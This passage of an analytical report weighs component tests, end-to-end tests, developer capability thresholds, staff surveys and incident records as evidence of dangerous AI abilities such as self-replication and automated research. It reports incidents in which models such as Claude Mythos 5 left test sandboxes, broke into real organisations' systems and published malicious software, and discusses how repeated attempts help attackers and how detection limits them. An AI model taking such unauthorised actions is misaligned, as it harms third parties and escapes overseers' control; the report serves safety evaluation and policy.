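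RepliBench's scores are even harder to combine because they allow ten attempts. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has an even chance of passing at least once in ten. If it had to get four such components right in a row on the first try, it would succeed about once in 50,000 times. If it could try each component ten times before moving on, it would succeed one time in sixteen. To benefit from the extra attempts, the agent must be able to tell that it has failed and still be free to try again. A sandbox that resets for every attempt lets it try again, but a real bank or cloud provider may close its account.

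Testing the parts separately also gives the agent a clean start for each one. In a real attempt, it would have to work from the results of its own earlier steps, just as the receptionist forwards calls using a record that may be out of date. This would matter most when keeping copies running for weeks, which is also the part that a short test can least represent. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separates "basic precursor skills" from "simplified self-replication" in its charts. The second category is closer to the whole job but, as its name indicates, still simpler than a real attempt.

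The lack of proof that a model can do a whole task matters less for a safety decision than it would to an employer. An employer who overestimates an agent gets bad work and can go back to hiring people, but a developer who waits for proof that a model can replicate itself may get it only when the model does so. Success on every component is therefore a good reason for stronger safeguards, even though it is weak evidence that the model would succeed at the whole task.

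### When one success is enough

Much of the evidence that agents can't yet do whole jobs transfers poorly to danger, because clients and attackers need different things. A firm would have no use for an agent that completes 3% of its projects. Someone who wants to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

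1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

Only 23 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success. Copies of a model can make attempts in parallel, so the cost of computing power may be almost the only limit on how many are made.

An attack doesn't have to satisfy a client. METR's reviewers rejected code that lacked documentation, and RLI's evaluators rejected a ring with crude prongs. Neither fault would matter in an attack, so end-to-end tests that apply professional standards can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

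People can also supply whatever the model lacks. In the job with ten tasks, an AI that could do nine was useless without someone to do the tenth, but a malicious person using the AI could do that task. When a person can fill the gaps like this, adding up the tasks an AI can do gives a better idea of the risk than asking whether it could do everything alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons that a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training.

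This comparison may overstate how much easier harm is than work, because the 95% figure assumes independent attempts, and attempts by the same model rarely are. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash failed all eight attempts at 63% of the tasks. Suppose a model with a 3% average success rate always succeeds against 3% of targets and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target then have a 3% chance of success, the same as a single attempt, while a hundred attempts on different targets still have a 95% chance of at least one success. Repetition therefore helps an attacker much more if they will accept any target than if they want a particular one.

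Defenders may also notice. An employer gives an agent the files and passwords it needs, whereas a defender withholds them and watches for anyone trying to get them. If each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting somebody who stops all further attempts, a long series with success rate p succeeds with a probability of about

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 3% and a limit of 100 attempts, the results are:

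| Chance that a failed attempt ends the series | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

Even fairly unreliable detection thus removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts, provided that somebody acts on the alert. Severe harm as OpenAI defines it would usually also take a long series of successes, which creates more chances to be caught. The product rule still applies to such a plan, even if each break-in needs only one successful attempt.

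### Tasks, roles and the pace of research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The thresholds for AI research used to be closer to task tests. In 2024 Anthropic checked its models against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it adopted two thresholds instead, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. None of the three leading developers' current thresholds for AI research is worded as a list of tasks or a task length:

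| Developer and policy | Worded as a role | Worded as the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Progress in AI at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
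| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Although this definition refers to an assistant, it measures the model's effect, so a model could reach the level without being able to do an assistant's whole job, by doing half of the job very fast for every researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached this level in November, while the cheaper Sol did not.

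OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, but in November its ratings still used the same two levels.

A threshold worded as a role has the advantage of covering the whole job directly, but nobody has a test for it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist, and that no outside body assessed GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several assessed its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The details of a role threshold also affect which models cross it. A model that could replace every researcher at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's line but probably not Google DeepMind's.

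Measuring the pace of research avoids any argument about which tasks make up the job. If progress doubles, it doesn't matter whether the AI did everything or removed one bottleneck. Anthropic distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress.

The drawback is delay, and OpenAI itself calls its measure of pace a lagging indicator. Its example of the faster pace is one generation of models every four weeks. If "several months" means three, about three generations would appear before anyone could confirm that the company had crossed the line. Google DeepMind's version also applies only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's can apply earlier because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

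Pace is also hard to measure precisely. The range of speed-ups that METR considered plausible for Anthropic in October runs from well below Anthropic's own threshold to well above it, and the whole range is below OpenAI's fivefold standard.

The policies differ more on autonomy outside research. OpenAI treats self-replication and long sequences of harmful action without human direction as subjects for research. It considers their threat models too immature to set thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Because this threshold depends on a model's circumstances as well as its ability, the same model could cross it in one job but not in another.

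### What happened outside the tests

In 2026, models acted on real systems during tests that were meant to be confined to simulations. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each, an outside partner ran an exercise in which Claude was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and it then entered a security company's database.

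The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with one copy of the model working alone and no human intervention. These figures measure the model's working time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons, which measure human time. But the runs show that current models can sustain a course of action against real, unprepared targets for more than a day, which a component test couldn't have established and a simulation could only have suggested.

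Component tests ask a model to perform a dangerous step and record whether it succeeds. The incidents also showed what models would do without being asked, since nobody had requested an attack on a real company. Anthropic found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on.

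Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it built a simulation with those features, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The behaviour was far rarer in ordinary runs. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a thousand random test runs would have a 4% chance of including at least one such run. At the simulation's rate of 82%, two runs would have a 97% chance. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the search covered several models and many harmless exercises, while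 the simulation used a program that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, they suggest that the danger came mostly from rare conditions, and that repeating the usual tests would have been a slow way to find it.

In the simulation, the models took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the percentages imply for real systems.

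The four cases fall well short of the outcome that RepliBench addresses. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, had goals beyond the exercise or hid what they had done. The models were also running without the released products' safeguards, and Anthropic calculates that one set of these would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions. Such actions can therefore happen without a configuration error.

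Even a real incident may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI needed to explain itself if this didn't count as "Critical". OpenAI had rated its newest model one level lower. One version of the Critical threshold requires a model to exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, which a single attack can't demonstrate. The other requires a model to carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. Wildeford's case looks stronger under that version.

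### Comparing the evidence

Component tests, end-to-end tests, staff surveys and incident records have different blind spots:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | That a necessary step is out of reach | Unlisted steps, other routes, the work of joining steps, and what a model does unasked |
| End-to-end tests | That a model can do the whole under test conditions | Rare conditions, real defences, and models that act differently in a simulation |
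| Staff surveys | That people inside a company think AI has changed their work | Dangers outside that work, and changes that staff misjudge |
| Incident records | That something has happened in the real world | Events nobody detected, and abilities that no situation has yet called for |

Staff surveys are least relevant to self-replication, since researchers have no everyday experience of it. They are more useful for thresholds worded as roles, because a researcher can say whether an agent could take over a colleague's work, including parts that no task list mentions. But staff notice usefulness more readily than danger. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the difference in safety test results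 was small, within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

Incident records include only the incidents that someone has found. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 but was not found until August, because Anthropic's first search had missed that set of runs. The company then searched 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The search is fairly good evidence of Claude's past behavior but very little evidence of what it could do, because records can't show how a model would respond to a task with no permitted solution if it has never been given one.

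End-to-end tests could close some of this gap. Anthropic has added exercises with no permitted solution and is adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of steps and groups of agents. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But long tests are expensive, so testers can run few of them, and METR already has trouble getting reliable measurements from long, harmless tasks.

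No test settles the question for models in the wide range between failing a component task and causing a real incident, and the most capable models are now in that range. A policy has to specify who bears the burden of proof for these models. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and awareness of surroundings applies once the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, so uncertainty alone triggers a review of the risk. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage make a strong argument that the models won't, though it says it can't promise to meet that standard alone. OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement requires evidence that the model has already become a superhuman researcher or made research five times as fast.
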